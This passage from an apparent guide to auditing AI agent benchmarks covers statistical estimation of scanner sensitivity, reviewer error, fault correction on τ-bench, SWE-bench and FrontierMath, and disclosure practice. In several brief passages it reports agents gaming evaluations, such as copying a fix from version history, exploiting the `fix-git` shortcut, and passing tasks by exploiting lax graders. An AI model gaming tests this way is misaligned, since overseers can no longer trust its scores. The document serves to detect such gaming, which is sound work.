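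The raw counts suggest that the scanner caught 36 of 38 faults, a sensitivity of 95%. They also suggest that 38 of 140 transcripts, or 27%, are faulty. Both figures are wrong because reviewers read half of the flagged transcripts but only one in 11 of the others. The auditor can correct for this by multiplying each confirmed fault by the number of transcripts it represents:

| | Transcripts | Read | Confirmed faults | Weight | Estimated faults |
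|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 60 | 36 | 120 ÷ 60 = 2 | 72 |
| Not flagged | 880 | 80 | 2 | 880 ÷ 80 = 11 | 22 |
| Total | 1,000 | 140 | 38 | | 94 |

The estimated fault rate is 94 out of 1,000, or 9.4%. The scanner flagged about 72 of the 94 faults, so its estimated sensitivity is 77%.

This method is called inverse-probability weighting, because each transcript's weight is 1 divided by its probability of selection. In symbols, πᵢ is the probability that the auditor selected transcript i, yᵢ is 1 if reviewers confirmed a fault in it and 0 if not, and fᵢ is 1 if the scanner flagged it and 0 if not. Adding up over all the transcripts that reviewers read gives

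estimated faults = Σ (yᵢ ÷ πᵢ)

estimated sensitivity = Σ (fᵢyᵢ ÷ πᵢ) ÷ Σ (yᵢ ÷ πᵢ)

Weighting can greatly change a result. In Mohl and colleagues' test of the scanner for ambiguous answer formats, GPT-5.4 flagged 14 of the 20 faults that reviewers confirmed. Its sensitivity was 70% before weighting and 25% after. The six faults it missed came from the much larger unflagged group, so each one represented about seven times as many transcripts, on average, as each fault it caught.

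The auditor needs to record the selection probabilities when drawing the sample, because reconstructing them later is often impossible. Transcripts queued for review because of a high priority score have no selection probability, so only the random draws from each group belong in the estimate.

### How many faults the scanner may have missed

The estimate of 22 missed faults is based on only two transcripts. A standard 95% interval for 2 out of 80 (the Wilson interval) runs from about 0.7% to 8.7%, which means 6 to 76 missed faults among the 880 unflagged transcripts. If the flagged group contains 72 faults, the scanner's sensitivity could be anywhere from 49% to 92%.

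Even if the unflagged sample contained no faults, which would make the estimated sensitivity 100%, up to about 32 faults could remain among the 880 transcripts, so the true sensitivity could be as low as 69%. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, points out that this gives people who evaluate their own search tools a perverse incentive to read less, since a smaller sample is less likely to turn up a missed item.

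Webber studies the same estimate in legal document searches, where lawyers need to know what share of the relevant documents a search found. He shows that the estimate tends to be too high when missed documents are rare and samples are small. In one example, the true share was 25%, but the estimates averaged 31%. He also warns against the usual symmetric interval (the estimate plus or minus a margin), which in one legal search had an impossible upper limit of 107%.

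Webber recommends a simulation instead, which takes a few lines of code:

1. For each group, draw a plausible fault rate from a beta distribution. Its two parameters are the number of confirmed faults plus 0.5 and the number of sound transcripts plus 0.5.
2. Use that rate to draw a number of faults for the transcripts that nobody read, and add the confirmed faults.
3. Calculate the sensitivity from the two totals.
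4. Repeat this thousands of times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

For the example, this gives a sensitivity between roughly 50% and 93%.

Showing that a scanner is very sensitive takes much more reading. If the flagged group contains 72 faults, a sensitivity above 90% means the scanner missed fewer than eight. If it missed eight, the chance that reviewers would see none of them is roughly the unread share of the unflagged transcripts, raised to the eighth power. To bring this chance below 5%, reviewers would have to read about 275 of the 880 unflagged transcripts and find no faults.

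### Using published error rates instead

An auditor might try to avoid this work by correcting the scanner's flag rate with error rates from a published test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard formula. It is the same as the earlier correction for grader errors, but uses the flag rate instead of the pass rate and the scanner's error rates instead of the grader's.

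The scanner in the example flagged 12% of transcripts. In the published test for answer access, GPT-5.4 flagged 70% of faulty transcripts and 16% of sound ones. With those figures, the formula gives (0.12 − 0.16) ÷ (0.70 − 0.16), or −7%. A scanner that wrongly flags 16% of sound transcripts should have flagged more than 12% of the run, so the published false-positive rate doesn't apply here. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the same correction to compare reviews of scientific papers, replaces negative results with zero. Doing that here would give a fault rate of zero for a run with 38 confirmed faults.

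Measuring the error rates on the suite itself avoids this problem, but it rarely saves human work. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways to measure a model's accuracy on exam questions. In the first, people check a random sample of answers. In the second, people's labels are used to measure a model judge's error rates and then correct the judge's verdicts. Among 56 pairings of a model and a judge, the second method needed fewer human labels in six on a text benchmark and in none on a benchmark with images. Even these results assume ideal conditions, such as a free supply of answers already known to be right or wrong.

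Any uncertainty in the error rates also carries over to the corrected estimate. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), a corrected difference between two conditions ranged from −15 to +20 percentage points, so it didn't show which condition had the higher rate.

### Repeated attempts at the same task

Attempts at the same task share an instruction, a grader and an environment, so a fault in one attempt often appears in the others. The calculations so far don't account for this because they treat every transcript as independent. Running each of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks 20 times would produce 1,000 transcripts, but they would cover only 50 instructions and 50 answer keys.

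A common approximation for the number of independent transcripts in a sample is

effective sample = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

m is the number of attempts per task, and ρ measures how closely attempts at the same task resemble each other. If ρ is 0, they are no more alike than attempts at different tasks. If ρ is 1, either all attempts at a task have the fault or none do. The table shows what reviewers can rule out after finding no faults in 120 transcripts, assuming they miss none.

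| Sample of 120 transcripts | Effective sample | Fault rate it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt at each of 120 tasks | 120 | 2.5% |
| Eight attempts at each of 15 tasks, ρ = 0.5 | 27 | 11% |
| Eight attempts at each of 15 tasks, ρ = 1 | 15 | 18% |

Mohl and colleagues suggest that treating similar transcripts as independent may make intervals too wide. However, treating repeated attempts at one task as independent makes the intervals too narrow.

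An auditor should therefore cover as many tasks as possible before reading a second attempt at any of them. One way is to draw tasks at random from those with unflagged attempts, then draw one unflagged attempt at random from each. Each transcript's weight is the inverse of its probability of being read, which depends on both draws. If the auditor draws 80 of 200 tasks, and one of these has four unflagged attempts, each of those attempts had a probability of 80/200 × 1/4 = 0.1 of being read, so the one drawn has a weight of 10.

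Repeats are still useful for finding faults that affect only some attempts, such as a crashed container or a shortcut that the agent takes one time in five. They also help after a reviewer confirms a fault, because the other attempts show whether the whole task is broken. If the two missed faults in the example came from the same task, they might be evidence of only one bad task.

To calculate an interval from a sample that includes several transcripts of the same task, the auditor can use a cluster bootstrap. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* resamples whole papers, and an audit can resample whole tasks. The auditor draws tasks from the sample with replacement until there are as many as in the original sample, keeps all the transcripts and weights for each, and recalculates the estimate. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the estimates form the interval.

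This method works poorly when very few tasks contain a missed fault. If the example's two missed faults came from two different tasks out of 80, about 13% of the rounds would include neither, so the interval would extend to zero missed faults even though reviewers had confirmed two.

### Dividing a fixed number of reviewer hours

At 15 minutes each, the 140 transcripts in the example take 35 hours to read. The auditor can compare ways of dividing those hours by estimating the variance of the total number of faults. For each group, with N transcripts, n of them read and a fault rate of p, the variance is

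N² × (1 − n/N) × p(1 − p) ÷ n

The variance of the total is the sum of the two groups' variances, and the 95% margin is 1.96 times its square root. The table assumes that 60% of flagged transcripts and 2.5% of the others have faults, and that each transcript comes from a different task. These margins are symmetric, so they are only good enough for comparing plans.

| Flagged transcripts read | Unflagged transcripts read | Margin on 94 faults | Margin on 77% sensitivity |
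|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 20 | ±60 | ±49 points |
| 60 | 80 | ±31 | ±24 points |
| 42 | 98 | ±29 | ±21 points |
| 28 | 112 | ±30 | ±20 points |

In the first row, reviewers check every flag before they read anything else. They find the most faults but learn very little about what the scanner missed. In the second row, which is the split used in the example, about 88% of the variance in the number of faults comes from the unflagged group, so any extra hours should go to reading unflagged transcripts.

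The third row uses Neyman allocation, which minimizes the variance of the estimated total by making the number of transcripts read in each group proportional to N × √(p(1 − p)). If reading times differ between groups, the auditor should also divide this quantity by the square root of the group's reading time per transcript. For example, if a flagged transcript takes 10 minutes and an unflagged one takes 20, the same 35 hours should cover about 49 flagged and 80 unflagged transcripts.

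The fourth row follows Webber's finding that drawing 20% of the sample from the flagged group and 80% from the rest works nearly as well as the best split in a range of situations. Its estimate of precision is less certain than the second row's, with a margin of ±16 points instead of ±9. An auditor who needs to correct individual scores may still have to check every flag, and should set aside separate time for that.

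Neyman allocation requires fault rates that the auditor doesn't know yet, so it helps to start with a pilot of perhaps 20 transcripts from each group. But if the pilot finds no faults in the unflagged group, the formula would assign no further reading to that group, even though more reading is needed there. Adding 0.5 to the number of faults and 1 to the number of transcripts avoids this, because 0 out of 20 becomes 0.5 out of 21, or 2.4%.

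An auditor can also use more than two groups, such as by separating transcripts that both scanners flagged from those that only one flagged. Reading the same number from each group is usually a mistake if the groups differ greatly in size. Choi and colleagues grouped a model's exam answers by the model's stated confidence and simulated audits with 200 human labels. The estimate of the model's accuracy was typically off by 4.6 points when the audits sampled equally from each group, and by 2.5 points when they sampled in proportion to group size.

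### When reviewers make mistakes

All of these estimates treat the reviewers' answers as correct, but even careful reviewers disagree. The table shows what the true figures behind the example's counts would be if the reviewers had made various mistakes.

| Reviewers' mistakes | Flagged faults | Missed faults | Total | Scanner's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 22 | 94 | 77% |
| They overlook 20% of faults in both groups | 90 | 28 | 118 | 77% |
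| They overlook 10% of flagged faults and 50% of unflagged ones | 80 | 44 | 124 | 65% |
| They wrongly confirm a fault in 1% of sound transcripts | 72 | 13 | 85 | 84% |

If reviewers overlook the same share of faults in both groups, the estimated total is too low but the estimate of the scanner's sensitivity is unaffected. The case in the third row is more worrying because it makes the scanner look better than it is. It could easily happen if reviewers see the scanner's output, since flags direct them to the right messages but they have no such help with faults in unflagged transcripts.

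False confirmations have the largest effect where faults are rare. If reviewers wrongly confirmed a fault in one of every 40 sound transcripts, that alone could explain both faults they found among the 80 unflagged transcripts. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives a more extreme case from content moderation. If 0.1% of items break a rule and a model wrongly labels 0.1% of all other items as violations, about half of the violations it reports are false.

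Correcting false confirmations takes little work, because a second reviewer only has to reread the two transcripts. If one of them is sound, the estimate of missed faults falls from 22 to 11, and the scanner's sensitivity rises from 77% to 87%.

Faults that reviewers overlook are harder to correct for. The auditor can plant a few transcripts with known faults among the unflagged ones and count how many the reviewers catch, although planted faults may be easier to spot than real ones. The auditor can also have two people or teams search the same transcripts independently and compare what they find.

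Two teams separately checked τ-bench's airline tasks for faults. Kirgis and colleagues flagged 25 tasks and a team at Amazon flagged 24, with 20 in common. Kirgis and colleagues caught 20 of the Amazon team's 24, or 83%. If they caught the same share of all faulty tasks, the total is 25 ÷ 0.83 = 30. Together the teams flagged 29 different tasks, which suggests that both missed about one. The true total is probably higher if both teams tended to miss the same subtle faults, and lower if some of the tasks they flagged were sound.

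## Acting on the findings

When reviewers confirm a fault, the auditor has to decide what to do about the scores it affected. That depends first on whether the fault lies in one run or in the task.

### A fault in one run or in the task

A container crash spoils only the attempt in which it happens, but a hidden test that imports `_is_empty` can wrongly fail any attempt at the invoice task. To find out whether a fault lies in one attempt or in the task itself, the auditor reads other attempts at the same task and reruns it in a fresh environment. In one of τ-bench's airline tasks, for example, Kirgis and colleagues found that the simulated customer confused the direction of a flight. The auditor could replace the attempt if this happened in only one of 20, but if it happened in 12, the customer's instructions are probably ambiguous and the task needs repair.

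Some findings call for action on both the individual attempt and the task. If an agent copies a fix from the version history, the auditor should disqualify that attempt and block access to the fix so that other agents can't copy it too. Honest attempts at the same task can still count.

Rules for replacing attempts have to treat passes and failures alike. An agent that passes half of its attempts would score 75% if the auditor reran each failure once and kept every pass. If a tool outage justifies a rerun, the auditor has to rerun every attempt that had the outage, including those that passed.

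### Choosing a response

| Response | When it fits | Evidence needed | Error it risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regrade saved runs | Only the grader or answer key was wrong | The repaired grader gives known valid and invalid work the right score, and the saved runs contain all it needs | A new grading fault shifts scores unnoticed |
| Repair and rerun | The agent worked with a faulty instruction, tool or environment | The reference solution passes the repaired task and an empty submission fails | The repair makes the task easier or harder |
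| Exclude the task | Nobody can repair it, or not in time | Two reviewers confirm a fault that changes grades, under a rule written in advance | The remaining tasks are easier or harder than the full set |
| Disqualify a run | The agent used a prohibited answer | The message where the agent used it, and the rule against it | Penalizing a harmless lookup |
| Report a range | Reviewers can't settle some verdicts, or records are missing | The number of open verdicts for each agent | The range leaves out faults that nobody found |
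| Retire the suite | No repair would restore what the score should measure | Evidence that the fault is widespread and permanent | Users lose a long record of scores and move to a less tested suite |

The choice between regrading and rerunning depends mostly on whether the agent encountered the fault. The 25 faulty τ-bench airline tasks include faults of both kinds. In two tasks, type errors made the grader reject correct actions. The agents never encountered those errors, so a repaired grader could rescore the saved runs. In another task, the tool for upgrading a cabin changed only the price. Agents may have responded to that in many ways, and only new runs would show what they can do with a working tool.

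HAL has used two of the milder responses. Liu recounts that HAL withdrew all results from one scaffold after finding benchmark tasks among the worked examples in the scaffold's prompt. HAL also labels its general-purpose scaffold's airline scores as a lower bound because the grader never ran on many of the attempts.

A score range is easy to calculate when attempts are missing. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, OpenAI could run only 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models. If an agent passes 334 of the 477, its score is 70%. Counting the other 23 tasks as failures gives 66.8%, and counting them as passes gives 71.4%. An auditor can calculate a range for disputed verdicts the same way.

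A high share of faulty tasks is not enough reason to retire a suite. Epoch AI, the research organization that maintains the FrontierMath suite of very hard mathematics problems, found errors in 42% of them, but the suite stayed in use because experts could repair most of the errors. Contamination is a better reason, because nobody can remove the answers from a model that has trained on them. It contributed to OpenAI's decision to retire SWE-bench Verified. But the replacement that OpenAI recommended turned out to have faults too, so an auditor should check a replacement before recommending it.

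### Excluding half of τ-Bench Airline

Kirgis and colleagues excluded all 25 faulty tasks, half of the airline set. In nine, the answer key conflicted with the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and the other eight had errors in the database, a tool or the grading.

They measured the effect with pass^5, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of five attempts. If an agent made n attempts at a task and c succeeded, the estimate for that task is

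pass^5 = C(c, 5) ÷ C(n, 5)

C(c, 5) is the number of ways to choose five attempts out of c. The agent's score is the average over all tasks. With exactly five attempts, a task scores 1 if all five succeeded and 0 otherwise.

Thirteen agents averaged 20.8% on the original set of tasks and 40.0% after the faulty tasks were excluded. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the faulty tasks had hidden about half of the agents' capability.

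Much of this jump comes from removing low-scoring tasks. If half of the tasks average 40.0% and the whole set averages 20.8%, the excluded half must have averaged 1.6%. Dropping any 25 tasks with a pass^5 of zero would have raised the score to 41.6%, even if nothing was wrong with them. The evidence that these 25 were faulty comes from the manual review and from a team at Amazon that independently flagged 20 of them, not from the higher score.

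Pass^5 magnifies false fails because it requires all five attempts at a task to pass. If a grader randomly rejects one valid attempt in ten, a perfect agent's pass^5 falls from 100% to 59% (0.9⁵). False passes at the same rate have little effect, because an agent that can't do the task would need five in a row.

The agents might not score 40.0% on a repaired set of 50 tasks, because the repaired tasks might be harder than the 25 that remained. With only 25 tasks, the 95% margin of error for a single agent near 40% can be as large as 19 points. Excluding tasks can also change what a suite emphasizes. In 13 of the remaining 25 tasks, the simulated customer has instructions to push for something the policy forbids. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash have about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in to such customers roughly four times as often. The corrected score doesn't show this difference,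 which would matter to a company choosing a customer-service agent.

### How exclusions change rankings

ABA's researchers recalculated public leaderboards after removing flagged tasks. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* reports in its abstract that average performance rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. These figures are almost certainly percentage points, because the appendix measures the same kind of change in points. When the researchers removed tasks with major or minor issues, the top 15 entries on SWE-bench Verified each gained between 10.7 and 13.2 points. A relative increase of 9.9% on a score of 76% would be only 7.5 points, which is less than any of those gains.

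Removing only the tasks with major issues had a much smaller effect. The top 15 entries then gained 4.1 to 5.3 points on SWE-bench Verified and 3.1 to 9.3 points on Terminal-Bench 2. The headline figures therefore appear to come from the broader rule.

The leaders held up fairly well. The top three on SWE-bench Verified kept their places under both rules, as did the top entry on Terminal-Bench 2. Below them, the order depended on the rule:

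| Entry | Published | Without major issues | Without major or minor issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SWE-bench Verified* | | | |
| Warp | 75.6%, 11th | 79.7%, 15th | 88.3%, 4th |
| EPAM with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8%, 5th | 81.3%, 7th | 87.5%, 13th |
| Sonar with Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 74.8%, 15th | 80.0%, 14th | 88.0%, 7th |
| *Terminal-Bench 2* | | | |
| Droid with GPT-5.3-Codex | 77.3%, 7th | 83.8%, 5th | 89.5%, 2nd |
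| ForgeCode with Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.8%, 2nd | 84.9%, 2nd | 88.2%, 5th |

Warp falls four places under one rule and rises seven under the other. Many of these entries are so close that a handful of tasks can reorder them, so the choice of rule matters more than it seems to.

The broader rule also throws out more sound tasks. Human raters agreed with a smaller share of ABA's minor findings than of its major ones. The leaderboard exercise used findings from agent runs, and on SWE-bench Verified the raters checked only the major ones. A task automatically flagged for a minor issue is better sent to a reviewer than deleted.

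### Why audits tend to raise scores

Removing flagged tasks raised the average score on all five benchmarks that the ABA researchers recalculated. Such increases can occur when auditors mainly examine failures. They will then mainly find false fails, and correcting only those raises the score even if false passes are just as common.

Suppose an agent makes one attempt at each of 100 tasks. It solves 50, but the grader wrongly fails ten of those and wrongly passes ten of the 50 it didn't solve. The errors cancel out, so the observed score is still 50%.

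| What the auditor does | Observed score | True success rate on the same tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 of 100 (50%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Excludes the ten false fails | 50 of 90 (56%) | 40 of 90 (44%) |
| Excludes the false fails and the false passes | 40 of 80 (50%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |
| Regrades only the false fails | 60 of 100 (60%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |

Every task excluded in the second row was faulty, but the score was correct before the audit and is 11 points too high after it.

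To find faulty tasks in τ-bench, Kirgis and colleagues began with tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time and tasks that more capable agents failed relatively more often. They then gave model judges a rubric whose first step was to stop if the run wasn't marked as a failure. (The paper also says that the judges didn't see the result, which is hard to reconcile with that step.) This is a sensible way to find tasks that reject good work, but it isn't designed to find tasks that accept bad work. The do-nothing agent showed that τ-bench has many of the second kind, and any among the 25 tasks that remained still inflate the 40.0%.

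The ABA researchers checked whether their auditor was only flagging tasks that agents had failed. On most of the benchmarks they compared, the audit that used agent runs flagged about as many passed tasks as the audit that used only files, or more, so failure alone doesn't explain the flags. But a task that an agent passed can still have a test that is too strict, so the comparison doesn't show that ABA finds false passes as readily as false fails. ABA missed the `fix-git` shortcut in Terminal-Bench 2 even when it had agent runs to read.

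The bias can also run the other way. Yu and colleagues examined only patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests, and their corrections lowered scores.

### Keeping the correction fair

An auditor can avoid most of this bias with four precautions:

1. **Sample passes and failures.** The auditor draws some of each at random for every agent, alongside the suspicious cases. If reviewers read 10% of the failures and 2% of the passes, the estimates need weights.
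2. **Write the exclusion rule first.** The rule states how severe a fault must be, what evidence it needs, and what happens to disputed tasks. The auditor saves a dated copy before anyone calculates a corrected ranking.
3. **Hide the effect on the ranking.** The people who decide on exclusions shouldn't know which models would gain. Someone else can hold the scores until the list of tasks is final.
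4. **Publish both scores.** The original and corrected scores should appear side by side with the number of tasks behind each, and it helps to show what a stricter or looser rule would have done.

Unless an auditor fixes the rule in advance, readers can't tell whether they chose the broader ABA rule because it was better or because it put a favored system ahead. Publishing both scores lets readers judge how much the choice affects the results. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* also recommends publishing audit-adjusted scores alongside the raw ones.

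### The FrontierMath correction

On FrontierMath, the model can run Python while working on a problem, and submits a short program that returns the answer. On May 11, 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid, but waited for a thorough human review before releasing any corrected scores.

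The new version followed on June 12. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) gives these counts:

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 (hardest) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |

(The version 1 counts follow from the others.)

The final share of faulty problems, 42%, is higher than the third that the AI-assisted review had flagged. The human review may have found errors that the models missed, although the earlier figure counted only fatal errors. Epoch repaired 135 of the 147 faulty problems, so the new version is nearly as large as the old one. Repairs were less successful in Tier 4, the top tier, where Epoch removed seven of the 19 faulty problems.

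According to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an agency's account of the release, all models' scores rose while the rankings stayed broadly the same. This is consistent with wrong answer keys having lowered the scores of all the strong models by similar amounts.

### Versions and repeat audits

Any change that could alter a verdict needs a new version number, even if it affects only one task. Epoch AI kept version 1 of FrontierMath available, so people can still check older claims. On the τ²-bench leaderboard, results from release 2.0.0 appear on a separate tab from the 1.x results, with a warning not to compare the two.

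To compare scores across two versions of an evaluation, the maintainers can run a few of the same models on both. If one model scores 60% on the old version and 68% on the new one, a newer model that scores 75% on the new version is probably better by about 7 points, not 15.

An audit also goes out of date as models improve, because faulty tasks make up a growing share of the remaining failures. Suppose 15 of a suite's 500 tasks reject every valid solution. Those 15 are under 8% of the failures for a model that fails 200 tasks, but half for a model that fails 30. An error rate that was tolerable when the suite was new can then decide which of two leading models ranks first. Stronger agents also find shortcuts that weaker ones overlooked.

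Scores can rise too quickly for a fixed annual audit, as they did on SWE-Bench Pro within eight months. It makes more sense to repeat the audit whenever the best model's failure rate has halved since the last one, and after any change to the grader or the environment. Between audits, a monthly run of the reference solutions will catch drift.

### What to disclose

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every published leaderboard include an audit trail. The trail would record how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated details its tests require, what the maintainers did about leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the leaderboard would show separate scores for the cleaner part and the rest.

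An auditor's report needs somewhat more, because readers have to be able to judge the audit as well as the benchmark:

| Part of the report | What it should state |
|---|---|
| What was tested | Versions of the tasks, grader, environment, scaffold and model, with the date |
| Coverage | Tasks and attempts that never ran or never reached the grader |
| Selection | How the auditor chose transcripts, and how many were passes and failures |
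| Reviewers | Their expertise, agreement and financial interests |
| Error rates | The sensitivity and precision of each check, and the data behind them |
| Decisions | The exclusion rule, its date, and a list of faulty tasks with the action taken on each |
| Results | Original and corrected scores, with intervals |
| Open questions | Disputed cases and kinds of fault that nobody looked for |

The scaffold belongs in the first row because it can affect scores more than the faults do. The Decoder reports Epoch AI's finding that changing only the scaffold shifted SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking and up to 11 for GPT-5. Coverage is easy to overlook. Liu cites a review of 50 code repositories, none of which reported failed or skipped runs.

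Financial interests can be simple to state. For example, Epoch AI discloses on FrontierMath's page that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to some of its problems.

Each entry in the list of faulty tasks should give enough detail for someone else to reach the same decision. For the invoice task, an entry might read: "The hidden tests import `_is_empty`, which the instruction never mentions. A valid one-line fix scored 0. We removed the import in version 1.1. Regrading 40 saved attempts changed nine verdicts from fail to pass."

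### What to keep private

A full public record has drawbacks. Publishing hidden tests and reference solutions lets future models train on them and lets agents with web access look them up. Transcripts may contain personal data, and they can also reveal a company's prompts and tools or how its model reasons.

But secrecy has drawbacks too. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI published its findings on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro without labels for individual tasks. Other users know that roughly 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks are broken, but they have to repeat the audit to find out which. The tasks were already public, so a list of task numbers and fault types would have leaked very little.

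Companies' internal benchmarks are harder to check. OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on an internal coding benchmark, but according to Ganhotra the announcement includes nothing about the tasks or how anyone vetted them. Ganhotra wants internal benchmarks to have the same audit trail as public leaderboards. Kirgis and colleagues suggest removing identifying details from transcripts and giving independent evaluators controlled access to the rest. They also call for a public registry of each benchmark's known faults, since reports of them are now scattered across papers, blog posts and social media.

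There are options between full release and secrecy. FrontierMath keeps all but 12 of its problems private, which protects the answers but prevents outsiders from verifying the 135 repairs. HAL publishes its transcripts as encrypted archives, and a script on its website contains the passphrase. Encryption keeps the plain text out of search engines and careless data collection, but anyone who wants to audit the leaderboard can still read it. Liu found all three HAL errors in the decrypted transcripts. But an agent with a shell and internet access could run the same script, so this encryption wouldn't be enough for a suite whose agents can browse freely.

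For most suites, it is reasonable to publish the rules, the scores, the error rates and a fault label for every affected task, and to give outside reviewers the task text and transcripts under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor should withhold the working details of a shortcut until the maintainers have fixed it. Fault labels make it easier for a developer to quote a score on whichever subset its model does best on, but readers can spot this if the official corrected score is public. A company with a fully private benchmark can have an outside auditor inspect it and publish the fault counts and the original and corrected scores. Readers would still have to trust the auditor, so the report should name the auditor and whoever paid for the work.
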